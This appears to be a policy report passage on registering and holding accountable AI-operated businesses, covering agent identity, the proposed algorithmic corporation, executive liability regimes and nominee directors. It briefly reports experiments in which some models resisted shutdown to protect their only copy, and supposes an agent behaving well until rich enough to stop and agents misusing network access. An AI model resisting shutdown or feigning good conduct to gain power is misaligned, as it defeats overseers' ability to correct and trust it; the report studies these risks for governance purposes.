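A registry has to decide what each number identifies. Luna runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, as many other agents do. If the number belonged to the model, revoking it over Luna's conduct would shut down every other business that used the same model. Chan would attach the number to an instance, which is one running copy of the model, such as a single chat session. That would show which copy acted, but the copy might last only a few minutes, and an agent with a bad record could start again with a new number. A number for the role of Andon Market's manager would last longer, but the lab could replace the model overnight, and the wholesaler would then be trusting a reputation based on the old model's conduct.

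Hadfield and colleagues say that an identity system must follow agents as they copy, split and merge, whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. They do not explain in detail how a registry would do this.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out cheap open-source agents to test nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the version of Claude recorded in the logs. The original agent and its copies could count as one agent or as 18, and the logs alone aren't enough to decide.

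Registered identities face problems besides copying. Agents from different companies can work as one group, and an agent can have its model, instructions and memory replaced piece by piece. Researchers also can't reliably read an agent's goals from its internal workings, so two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

Arbel and colleagues separate two problems in identifying AI agents. One is thin identity, which means linking each action to a human who may have to answer for it, much as banks link payments to customers. This link is enough when that person was careless or dishonest. They think it will often fall short, though, because even careful people can't predict or watch everything their agents do. Arbel and colleagues compare relying on thin identity alone to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's murderous rampage but could never punish the employee.

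Thick identity means sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches the unit that caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, whose misdeeds are always blamed on Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins care equally about each other's success, one can take the punishment while the other carries on, so the law has to treat them as a single unit. The same applies to AI models, and *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) says that "Punishing Claude to deter Qwen would do no good."

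This only requires AI agents to adjust their behaviour when a penalty gets in the way of a goal, not to be conscious. It is less clear which unit an agent would protect. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which some models resisted shutdown more strongly when told that the computer held their only copy. They take this to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The models may also have been reacting to a more dramatic prompt.

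### The A-corp

To avoid counting agents, Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. Like other companies, it would be a legal person. A public register would name its owners, who would keep limited liability. One or more agents would hold the company's master key and could issue tokens with narrower powers to others. Any action taken with a valid key or token would count as the company's own, whichever copy of whichever model took it. The company could not escape liability by arguing that a subagent had exceeded its instructions.

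This addresses thin identity fairly directly, because every action carries the company's number and the register links that number to a human owner. In Delaware's proposed sandbox, however, the owner must be another entity.

The argument for thick identity relies on incentives. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal. It would hold both through the A-corp, and a court could take them away if the A-corp caused harm. An agent with the master key therefore has a reason to be careful about sharing it. Suppose one copy of Claude has to book a flight to Istanbul, and another wants to book one to Copenhagen. If the first shares the key freely, the second may spend the money on the Copenhagen flight. The first would do better to let the second research car services to the airport at first, and extend its powers as trust grows, as a founder does with a new employee. The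 A-corp would gradually come to act on the goals of the agents controlling it, so a fine on the A-corp would obstruct those goals.

Agents will sometimes misjudge each other, but Arbel and colleagues argue that selection will favour A-corps whose agents act together, even if no human understands how those agents are organised. An A-corp whose agents work against each other wastes its money, can no longer pay for computing power and fails.

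This kind of selection rewards coherence and profit, not necessarily good conduct. An A-corp that cheats its customers efficiently is still coherent, and it will survive unless courts catch it while it has assets to lose. Selection also comes too late for a supplier left unpaid when a badly organised company fails.

The incentive works only if the agents can use what the company earns. Arbel and colleagues admit in a footnote that a human owner might take everything as dividends and close the company. They reply that the owner of a successful A-corp might let its agents spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. But an owner has little reason to pay agents that work just as well without a salary.

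An agent might also set up a new A-corp for every risky deal. Arbel and colleagues expect registration costs, capital requirements and the inconvenience of running many companies to discourage this. Whether they would depends largely on the amounts, since a $1,000 fee would not deter an agent that expected to make $50,000 from each fraud.

Two further objections concern power. The first is that an AI agent could behave well until it was rich enough to stop, and that the A-corp would help it get rich. Arbel and colleagues answer that wealth held in registered companies is visible and can be seized, and that other A-corps would defend a legal order they profit from. The second objection is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose power to AI over time. They reply that AI will earn a large share of income with or without A-corps, and that people can tax A-corps and vote for limits on them.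 This second reply assumes that people keep their political influence, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken as states come to depend less on people.

The proposal would eventually require agents acting in public to use an A-corp, and businesses to check their credentials. Arbel and colleagues do not think customer demand is enough, because a pedestrian hit by an automated vehicle never chose to deal with its operator, and a money launderer would rather not know who they are dealing with. Hadfield and colleagues are less sure that a new legal person is needed. They point out that existing company and injury law may be adequate, and that people could use the new entity to shift liability away from themselves.

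The A-corp's owner is identifiable and can lose the investment, but the business is designed to be run by AI. It is close to the machine corporation that Hoel and Aguirre want to prohibit, with a human registered as its owner.

### Who registered and who directs

Older identifiers have the same limit. A car's number plate, the model for Hoel and Aguirre's registry, lets the police identify the registered keeper but not the driver. British law partly closes this gap by making it an offence for the keeper to withhold the driver's name. Legislators could similarly require the registered person to say who was directing an AI agent on a given day. But while a moving car has usually had a driver, the registered person may truthfully answer that nobody was directing the agent, so the law would also have to make it an offence to leave an agent undirected.

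A company number identifies a legal record, so it stays the same even if every director and employee is replaced. Arbel and colleagues borrow this property for the A-corp. The legal entity identifier, a 20-character code, similarly identifies companies across borders. Regulators introduced it after the 2008 financial crisis, when banks had struggled to work out how much the many companies in the Lehman Brothers group owed them. European Union rules stop investment firms from trading for a company that lacks one, which shows that a duty to check can make an identifier nearly universal in a regulated market. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* also uses company registration and financial identifiers as models for registering AI agents. Owners would receive limited liability as an inducement to register, and courts could remove it from those who abuse it.

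| Identifier | Attached to | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car number plate | One physical vehicle | The registered keeper | Who was driving |
| Company number | A legal record | That the company exists, and often its directors' names | Who makes its decisions |
| Legal entity identifier | A legal entity in any country | Its name, and often its parent companies | The humans who direct it |
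| Agent identifier | Not settled: a model, a copy or a role | Who registered the agent, and perhaps what it may do | Whether anyone directs it |

In the candle purchase, the founder could show a passport once, set Luna's token to renew every month and never look at an order again, and every wholesaler's check would still succeed. Asking the founder to sign each order might not help, since NIST warns that people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" without thinking. Better evidence that the founder directs Luna would be the founder's own actions in the log, such as lowering a spending limit, refusing an order or testing whether revocation worked. To show that a person directs an agent, a registry would have to collect those records as well as the person's name.

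## What happened when law made executives personally responsible

The founder in the candle example would need a reason to make the effort of lowering a spending limit or refusing an order. For more than eighty years, lawmakers have tried to give executives such a reason by making them personally answer for what their companies do. Their rules were meant for banks, food warehouses and company accounts, but are the nearest available test of whether personal responsibility changes how an organisation behaves. The results suggest that it often does, though much of the evidence comes from people describing their own conduct.

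### Britain's senior managers

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to committee decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and later covered insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators enforce it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

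A regulator must approve each senior manager, such as the chief executive or the head of technology, before they start work. The firm writes a statement of responsibilities for each manager and a map of all the statements, so that no important area lacks an owner. Managers must then take "reasonable steps" to make sure their part of the business follows the rules. If something goes wrong, the regulator can look up who was responsible and ask what they did. A manager who took sensible precautions has a defence even if the precautions failed.

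Employers must certify each year that staff below that level who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. Firms must also ask for references covering a new recruit's past six years. Separate pay rules delay part of senior bankers' bonuses so that the bank can cancel that part if a problem appears later.

For its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the PRA surveyed 140 firms, of which about 120 answered. Among the senior managers who responded, 94% said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 96% of the firms. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the firms surveyed were less than 10% of those the PRA regulates. A bigger problem is that the PRA ran the survey itself, and few bankers would tell their own regulator that its main reform had failed. The PRA also advises caution about the figures. The survey had no comparison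 group of similar firms outside the regime.

Bank employees have less reason to give flattering answers. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked them each year whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is probably the best figure in the evaluation, but the survey covered a wider range of people over those years, and memories of the crisis were fading.

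Later interviews gave a more mixed picture. In *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024), some senior industry figures described more conscientious decisions and clearer records, while others described managers who "lawyer up" and avoid risk to protect themselves. Interviewees did not support the claim that candidates demanded extra pay to take on the liability. A survey by the banking trade body UK Finance, reported in its *SMCR*, found that managers understood their accountability, but some respondents complained that firms focused on recording decisions instead of on their wider culture.

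Penalties have been rare. In the regime's first four and a half years, firms notified the PRA of disciplinary action against senior managers 16 times. With about 7,850 senior roles, that is roughly one notification a year for every 2,200 roles. The managers may have behaved very well, or their employers may have been reluctant to report them. Between January 2016 and late 2020, the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals. Most of the cases it had finished by then concerned breaches of older rules. The PRA had never formally rejected a candidate for a senior role, although firms withdrew 98 applications in the year to September 2020, some perhaps because they expected a refusal.

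In the first prominent case, in 2018, the two regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran (2023) notes a later fine against the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank. Hickman and Brener's interviewees disagreed about whether so few cases meant the regime was failing or preventing trouble.

If the regime did change behaviour, everyday contact between banks and supervisors probably contributed more than the fines did. About 70% of PRA supervisors said the regime helped them hold individuals to account. After important meetings, supervisors increasingly wrote to banks to ask which senior manager would deal with a given risk. A manager named in this correspondence can expect to be asked about the risk at the next meeting.

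Ministers now consider the regime too expensive. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out a plan, shared with the regulators, to halve the burden on firms. The statute would no longer require yearly certificates. For some senior roles, firms could assess candidates themselves and notify the regulator instead of seeking approval. Several respondents to the consultation that began in July 2025 said the certificate had become a formality. Many of them were firms that would save money, but the complaint is believable because some employers have to complete the form thousands of times a year.

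Most of the smaller changes took effect on 24 April 2026, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026). The rest depend on Parliament. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) reports that the necessary changes are part of wider financial services legislation. In October the regulators published a second round of proposals. The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) announced that far fewer roles would face enhanced checks. About 139,000 people would no longer need certificates, and firms would save an estimated £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that replacing approval with notification could let unsuitable people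 in.

Senior managers would keep their duties, even when the firm only has to notify the regulator of their appointment. Britain is therefore keeping personal responsibility at the top while dropping much of the paperwork for those below. A law that required the human behind every AI-operated business to provide a yearly certificate of fitness would copy the part Britain is abandoning. The move to notification also shows how a licence can turn back into registration ten or fifteen years after the crisis that produced it.

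### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

In one British case, an executive was responsible for a computer system that another company built and ran, so his position closely resembled that of a person who answers for an AI agent. TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, still used the computers of its former owner, Lloyds, when the Spanish bank Sabadell made its takeover bid in 2015. TSB decided to move to a new version of Sabadell's platform, which Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build, test and operate. Carlos Abarca, who had been chief executive of SABIS in Spain, became TSB's chief information officer.

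According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), Abarca's statement of responsibilities covered the bank's information technology and the design and management of the migration. He was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS, and the bank's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would make TSB's services unstable.

SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, and TSB had no contracts with them for this work. By late 2017 there were warnings, as services TSB had already moved, including cash machines and the mobile app, kept having problems. SABIS acknowledged that TSB might not be able to see the risks posed by SABIS's subcontractors. But Abarca did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

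On 5 April 2018, about two weeks before the main move, SABIS sent Abarca a letter saying it was confident that the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and one of the four most important subcontractors had not confirmed that it was prepared. Most of the confirmations SABIS had received listed outstanding work. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. He told the board in one paragraph of a 972-page memorandum that SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation was reliable, but the board's papers did not include the letter.

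TSB made the move over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived safely, but online, telephone and branch banking broke down. The problems affected all 550 branches and about 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve them fully.

The PRA concluded that Abarca had relied too much on the letter without investigating or challenging it. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, and it noted that he had played a key part in an earlier decision to postpone the move. It set the fine at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000 and took off 30% because he settled. He paid £81,620, about five and a half weeks' income. The two regulators had already fined TSB itself £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England.

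The PRA expected Abarca to find out whether the letter described finished work or only good intentions, and whether SABIS had questioned what its subcontractors told it. Nobody expected him to test the software himself. The same test could apply to a human responsible for an AI agent. The agent might report that all its suppliers have passed their safety checks, perhaps based on reports from subagents that the human has never seen. Relying on that statement would probably be no better a defence than relying on SABIS's letter was.

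The comparison with AI-run businesses is limited. Abarca had a department under him, and TSB had outside consultants who produced more than 40 reports. Abarca also had weeks to ask for better evidence about one event that everybody knew was risky. An AI agent may make thousands of decisions in that time, none of which obviously needs questioning. The fine came five years after the breakdown, by which time the founder of a small AI-run business could have closed it and started others.

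### Australia's accountable persons

Australia adopted a similar scheme after scandals in which its banks had charged fees for no service and sold customers unsuitable products. The Banking Executive Accountability Regime makes each bank register its "accountable persons" and state what each one is responsible for. It began in July 2018 for large banks and a year later for the rest, according to the banking regulator, APRA. A bank that breaks the rules can face a large fine, while an executive can lose a deferred bonus. The regulator can also bar executives from such posts.

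Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, combined a survey with 41 interviews across 15 organisations to see what the regime had changed. They found that executives felt more accountable, which made them more active and careful in managing risk. Sheedy explains the psychology in the slides *Risk Governance*. People who expect somebody important to judge their decisions tend to replace quick intuition with slower analysis. They look for more information and think about what a critic might object to.

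*Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021) reports that committees showed less groupthink, because members knew that an individual would answer for the result, and that senior managers consulted their risk departments more often. The main complaint was the work of documenting reasonable steps. There was little sign of excessive fear or of trouble recruiting executives. In early results from Sheedy, registered persons felt the most accountable, and feeling accountable was not associated with excessive stress.

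The interviewees were executives in risk, compliance and assurance. The regime had increased their influence, so they had some reason to like it. Eighteen were accountable persons themselves. A public inquiry into the banks was under way when the regime began, and in 2019 Westpac's chief executive and chairman lost their jobs over a money-laundering scandal. Canestrari-Soh thinks the regime strengthened the banks' reaction to these events, and that its effect may fade as people forget them. By early 2021 APRA had brought no cases under the regime. The banks that embraced it improved most, but they may have been better run to begin with.

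One of Sheedy's interviewees said that executives can't delegate accountability but have to rely on "the people and the structures beneath us" to do the work. An AI-operated business may have no people beneath the executive.

### Signing the accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley

American law has tried something narrower, holding executives responsible for the reports they sign. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company to certify that they have reviewed each quarterly and annual report and that, as far as they know, it contains no important falsehood. An executive who knowingly makes a false certification risks up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the false certification is also wilful, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million.

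The words "as far as they know" would seem to give executives a reason to know little. The Act partly prevents this by making them certify that they have set up controls that bring important information to them and have recently checked whether the controls work. A similar clause for AI-operated businesses would make the accountable human certify that complaints and warnings reach a person as well as the agent.

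Shortly before the Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of more than 900 of the largest listed companies to swear to their recent accounts, most of them by 14 August 2002. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), by Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem, tested whether investors learned anything from these oaths. If they did, shares in companies whose heads swore on time should have risen compared with the market, and shares in the others should have fallen. The three economists found no significant reaction in either group. Investors had apparently already worked out which companies had unreliable accounts.

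In *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, Beverly Hirtle (2006) found a different result for 42 bank holding companies covered by the same order, whose shares rose around the time they certified. Outsiders find it hard to judge the quality of a bank's loans, so they may learn more from an oath about a bank's accounts than from one about a retailer's. If so, they might also learn something from an oath about a business whose decisions are hard to find in an AI agent's logs. However, both studies measure what investors learned, so they could miss a case where the oath made an executive read the accounts more carefully but the share price didn't change.

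More troubling, executives seem to have switched after the Act to a method of raising reported profits that was harder to detect. Companies can raise them through accounting choices, such as assuming that more customers will pay their bills, or by changing the business, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), by Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys, found that the first practice had been growing and fell after 2002, while the second increased. The signatures cannot explain the whole change, because the same Act created a new regulator for auditors, and the collapse of Enron's auditor had frightened the whole profession.

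Executives also had their subordinates sign. The head of a company with 50 divisions cannot check every figure, so many companies have each division's manager sign a similar statement, and that manager may ask the people below to sign too. This can help, because a factory's manager knows whether its stock exists. It can also leave the chief executive with many signatures but little knowledge of the business. SABIS's letter to Abarca similarly relied on confirmations from subcontractors. In an AI-operated business, the AI agent may be the only party left to sign, and it can't go to prison for a false statement.

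Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to be charged under the certification rules. His hospital company, HealthSouth, had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, and all five of its former chief financial officers pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A judge in a civil case later ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion, but the criminal penalty depended on proving what he knew. Prosecutors would have even fewer witnesses to that if an executive let an AI agent keep the accounts.

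### The responsible corporate officer

An older American doctrine does not require proof that the executive knew about the violation. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and sold them under its own label. Some of the drugs were mislabelled or too weak. A jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree about the company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, without proof that he had known about the shipments. The majority reasoned that customers cannot test their own medicines, so the law may place the risk on people who can at least find out.

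The Court explained the limits of this responsibility in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse late in 1971. Park consulted the company's legal vice president, who said the Baltimore manager was dealing with the problem. In March 1972 inspectors found that conditions had improved but rodents remained. Park argued that he could not have done anything more useful than rely on capable subordinates. The jury convicted him, and his fines totaled $250.

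Under *Park*, prosecutors must prove that the officer had the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and failed to do so. The officer can argue that he was powerless, because the law does not require what is "objectively impossible". This argument was weak for Park because he already knew that his system of delegation had failed in Philadelphia.

Courts can send executives to prison even without proof that they knew about the violation. Jack DeCoster and his son Peter ran Quality Egg, an Iowa company whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010. The outbreak made an estimated 56,000 people ill. The DeCosters said they had not known the eggs were contaminated. But the company's tests had been finding salmonella in its barns and hens more and more often, and before July 2010 the company had not tested its eggs or kept them off the market. Both men pleaded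 guilty to misdemeanours, and each received three months in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the sentences in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016) by two votes to one.

Suppose an AI agent runs an online grocery and switches to a farm whose eggs carry salmonella, for reasons nobody can find in its logs. The grocery's president might say preventing this was impossible, because the agent decided in seconds and no human can read its reasoning. A prosecutor would reply that the president could have limited the agent to approved farms, had the eggs tested, or left purchasing to a person.

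Earlier courts have been unsympathetic to executives who claimed they could not have prevented a violation. In *United States v. Starr* (1976), a food company officer blamed mice in the warehouse on the ploughing of a nearby field and on a janitor who had not followed instructions. The appeals court thought an officer should have foreseen both. A court might similarly think an executive should foresee that an AI agent could ignore its instructions.

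Whether an officer was powerless to prevent the violation depends on the period the court considers. If it looks only at the seconds in which the agent acted, nearly every officer will have been powerless. Almost none will have been if the court goes back to the decision to use the agent, because they could always have chosen not to use it. Everyone who employed an opaque agent would then be guilty of whatever it did in breach of these statutes, and careful people might refuse the job. A legislature could avoid both results by making liability depend on whether the officer used the tests and limits available when the agent started work and after each warning.

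Prosecutors relying on *Park* must also prove that the defendant had authority. Delaware's draft allows a member representative to have no power over an AIC's agent, and such a representative would have a good defence. A company could even protect a compliant person from prosecution by giving that person no authority. For the doctrine to work on AI-operated businesses, a statute would have to give the required human the power to stop the agent and forbid anyone to take that power away.

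The doctrine would also need a wider scope, since courts apply it mainly to food, drugs and some environmental offences. There seems to be no good study of whether it has made food or medicine safer. Prosecutors seldom use it, so an effect would be hard to detect.

### Assigning responsibility without a penalty

Assigning responsibility to someone can change an organisation even when nobody risks prison or a fine. The best evidence comes from American employers' efforts to get more women and Black people into management. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, 2006) combined workforce reports that 708 private workplaces had filed with the federal government between 1971 and 2002 with a survey of which diversity programmes each had adopted, and when. This made it possible to compare each workplace before and after a programme began, while adjusting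 for other changes such as its size and the legal pressure on it.

Diversity training and evaluations of managers' diversity efforts, which try to change how individual managers behave, had the least effect. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. The broadest gains came where employers made somebody responsible for results by writing an affirmative action plan, appointing diversity staff or setting up a committee. After a workplace created a committee, the odds of being a manager rose by about 19% for white women, 27% for Black women and 12% for Black men. These changes are modest in absolute terms. A 27% rise in odds would take a group from 2% of management jobs to about 2.5%. Training and the other programmes also worked better in workplaces that had assigned responsibility.

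Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly's explanation fits the theory of decoupling. Managers may sincerely support a goal and still neglect it because they have more urgent work. Someone whose job is to pursue the goal keeps bringing it up and notices when nothing has happened. Their explanation supports the proposal for AI-operated businesses where it looks weakest, since it suggests that creating a role can change results before anyone proves a violation. It is also consistent with DiMaggio and Powell's remark that people in largely ceremonial posts may come to argue for their functions.

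But most of the employers chose these structures, and a new chief executive who cared about diversity might have both set up a committee and promoted more women. Following each workplace over time does not rule that out. The employers also gave the responsible people one goal and numbers to judge it by, whereas a human required by law would have to watch purchasing, safety, tax and everything else in the business. The most successful structure was a committee, so these results only weakly support a rule that relies on one person.

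An AI agent might be easier to direct than the managers in the study in one way, since it has no career to protect and may apply a new rule to every decision within minutes. This helps only if the agent follows the rule, which the responsible person would still have to check.

### What the effective regimes had in common

Where responsibility seems to have changed behaviour, people knew what they would answer for before anything went wrong. For example, British managers have a written statement of their responsibilities, and diversity committees have a goal. The human behind an AI-operated business would learn much less from being made "responsible for the company" than from being made "responsible for deciding which products the agent may sell and for withdrawing unsafe ones".

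Someone well informed also kept questioning the executives. British and Australian executives reported changes while fines were rare or absent, so the size of the penalty can't explain much. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the psychological experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability often does not improve judgement. People think harder if they know in advance that they will have to explain their decision-making to a well-informed audience whose opinion they can't guess. They tend to say what the audience wants to hear if they know what that is, and to defend what they did if they learn only afterwards that they must explain it. A supervisor who asks a founder each quarter how they tested the agent is therefore likely to achieve more than a prosecutor who arrives after the harm.

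The responsible people also had power. Abarca could help postpone a migration, and Park could have replaced the manager in Baltimore. Their liability depended more on how they used that power than on how things turned out, which made effort worthwhile. The better rules also made ignorance risky by requiring them to take reasonable steps or to set up controls that bring bad news to top executives.

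These executives also had human colleagues. Risk officers warned TSB's leaders that the migration was behind schedule, and bankers in Australia consulted their compliance departments. Colleagues like these can disagree with the boss, resign or write to a regulator. The person in charge of an AI-operated business may learn what it is doing only from the agent they are supposed to oversee. A law that copied these regimes would have to make up for the missing colleagues, for instance by sending customers' complaints directly to the responsible person and having an outsider test the agent.

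## People paid to lend their names, and compliance on paper

British bankers and American food executives took their jobs to run something, and the law could influence how well they ran it. But someone who agrees to be the accountable human for an AI-operated business may want only the fee. Such a person is a nominee, who lends their name to a role, usually for pay, while someone or something else makes the decisions. Hiring a nominee leads directly to ceremonial accountability. A company acting in good faith can also produce ceremonial accountability by setting up offices and procedures that it believes the law requires but that hardly affect what its AI agents do.

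### Nominee directors

Nominee directors are legal in most countries and often harmless. For example, a parent company may put one of its employees on a subsidiary's board. Nominees become a problem when they never look at the business. In the late 1990s, in *Official Receiver v Vass*, an English court banned a resident of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, from acting as a director. He had been a director of more than 1,300 companies and could not have known what most of them were doing.

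Nominees can also escape liability through the terms of their appointment. The founder of Weavering, a hedge fund in the Cayman Islands, appointed his brother and his stepfather as its directors, and they signed what he sent them. After the fund collapsed, a judge held them liable for $111 million. An appeal court reversed the decision in 2015 because the fund's rules made directors liable only for wilful neglect or default, and the court thought the two men had merely been careless.

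Since 18 November 2025, Britain has required new company directors to verify their identity before taking up the post, and existing directors to do so by their company's next annual filing. An estimated 6 to 7 million people would need to verify their identity by mid-November 2026, according to Taylor Wessing's *New identity verification requirements to start on 18 November 2025* (2025). Directors who act without verifying their identity commit an offence, as BTO's *Companies House confirms mandatory identity verification rollout from 18 November 2025* explains.

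Alexander & Co's *Reminder* (2025) quotes the head of Companies House, the British company registry, as saying that identity checks will help ensure that people running companies "are who they say they are". A nominee gives his real identity, so he passes. The checks stop invented and stolen names, and they make it easier to see when one person is a director of 200 companies, but they don't test whether that person runs any of them.

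The British checks also cover people with significant control, which usually means anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes, according to CMS's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*. The checks should reveal an honest owner behind a nominee director. They reveal less about a company with many small shareholders and an AI agent making the decisions, because a British company may report that nobody meets the definition.

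Singapore regulates the trade in nominee directors. Every company there needs at least one director who ordinarily lives in the country, so foreign owners hire residents as nominees. Since 9 June 2025, firms that sell corporate services have had to register with the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority and vet the nominees they supply, according to ACRA's *Corporate Service Providers Act 2024*. Rahmat Lim's *Corporate service providers to carry out fit and proper assessment* explains that nobody may work as a nominee director unless a registered firm has arranged the appointment and judged the person fit and proper.

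Companies must also tell the regulator which of their directors are nominees, which would help anyone inspecting AI-operated businesses. Before the rules took effect, Singapore Law Watch's *Nominee directors may seek higher fees under new laws* reported that industry observers expected nominees to charge more and clients to bear the cost. Higher fees discourage some frivolous companies, but a profitable company will pay them. Singapore's experience is also a warning about Pagano's bill in Argentina, which would require a resident human in every company. A residence requirement brings the named person within reach of the local courts, but it also creates demand for residents who lend their names for a fee.

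The United States, by contrast, has loosened its rules on reporting company ownership. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, was meant to end anonymous shell companies by making them report who owned or controlled them. Tens of millions of companies had to report under the original rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). In March 2025, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) exempted all companies formed in the United States. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and said it would delete what Americans had already reported.

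The Trump administration's decision to exempt US firms from ownership reporting leaves a gap in Hoel and Aguirre's plan for a national registry of AI agents. The registry could trace an agent to an American company, but the federal ownership database would no longer show who owned that company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the old reporting requirement a burden on millions of law-abiding owners, according to Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026). His complaint is fair, since most small companies hide nothing.

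In *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025), Andres Knobel of the campaign group Tax Justice Network foresaw that an AI agent might remotely hire a nominee to form a company in person. He proposes that every company have at least one human who is liable for it, preferably a local resident. A licensed professional, who would risk losing their licence by lying, could confirm that this person exists. Officials would repeat the check whenever the company changed hands, so that an agent couldn't avoid it by buying a company that already had a liable human. These measures would make it harder to operate with no human at all, but they would do little about a willing nominee, because the professional could truthfully certify that the nominee exists.

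### AI agents that hire people

AI agents can already advertise for human help on RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026. It lets software post paid tasks for people through the same kind of connection that agents use to search the web. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 listings from the site's first weeks and found that 99 had been posted through software channels. People can use those channels too, so the figure is not a count of listings posted by autonomous agents. Four listings sought someone to stand in for another person's professional identity, at a median of $60 an hour, the highest rate for any kind of abuse in the sample.

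People were eager for the work. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, and the median listing drew 29 applications. The workers could not tell whether a person or software was hiring them, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all those that had used a software channel.

A later count found fewer signs of agents acting alone. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 tasks advertised at the end of May, nearly all on RentAHuman. Only 72 were labeled as posted by an agent or bot, and these came from 20 display names. Nobody outside the site can verify the labels. In about 31% of all the tasks, the posters asked workers for proof of identity, so people on the site are used to being asked to identify themselves for small sums.

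The site's founder says in *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. One of them, a Hungarian artist, paid $70 for somebody to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them, which was not quite true because the artist was paying.

BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 an agent called Manfred filled out the federal form for an employer tax number and opened an insured bank account for its own company, and that no human signed the founding documents. Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian* attributes the claim that this was a first to ClawBank, the startup that developed Manfred. The Internal Revenue Service asks for a responsible party on the form, so a human is presumably named there, but that person need not have done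 anything else.

None of this shows an AI agent recruiting a nominee director on its own initiative. For now, a human owner who wants to stay hidden is more likely to do the hiring. But an agent would need no new abilities to do it, since the AI agent Luna has already recruited Andon Market's staff.

### Why a nominee with little to lose will sign

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, 200 AI-operated businesses each pay the same person $5,000 a year to act as nominee, or $1 million in total. Each business has a 0.5% chance per year, independent of the others, of doing something that brings a penalty on the nominee. The chance of a year with no penalties is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%.

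Those look like terrible odds. But the nominee owns only $100,000, and the first penalty takes all of it, so further penalties that year cost nothing. The expected loss is about $63,000, against $1 million in fees. (The nominee has to spend the fees as they arrive, or put them where creditors can't reach them.)

A bigger fine would not help, because only people unable to pay it would accept the work. If each penalty were $2 million, the average cost per firm would be $10,000 a year, twice the fee, so anybody able to pay would refuse.

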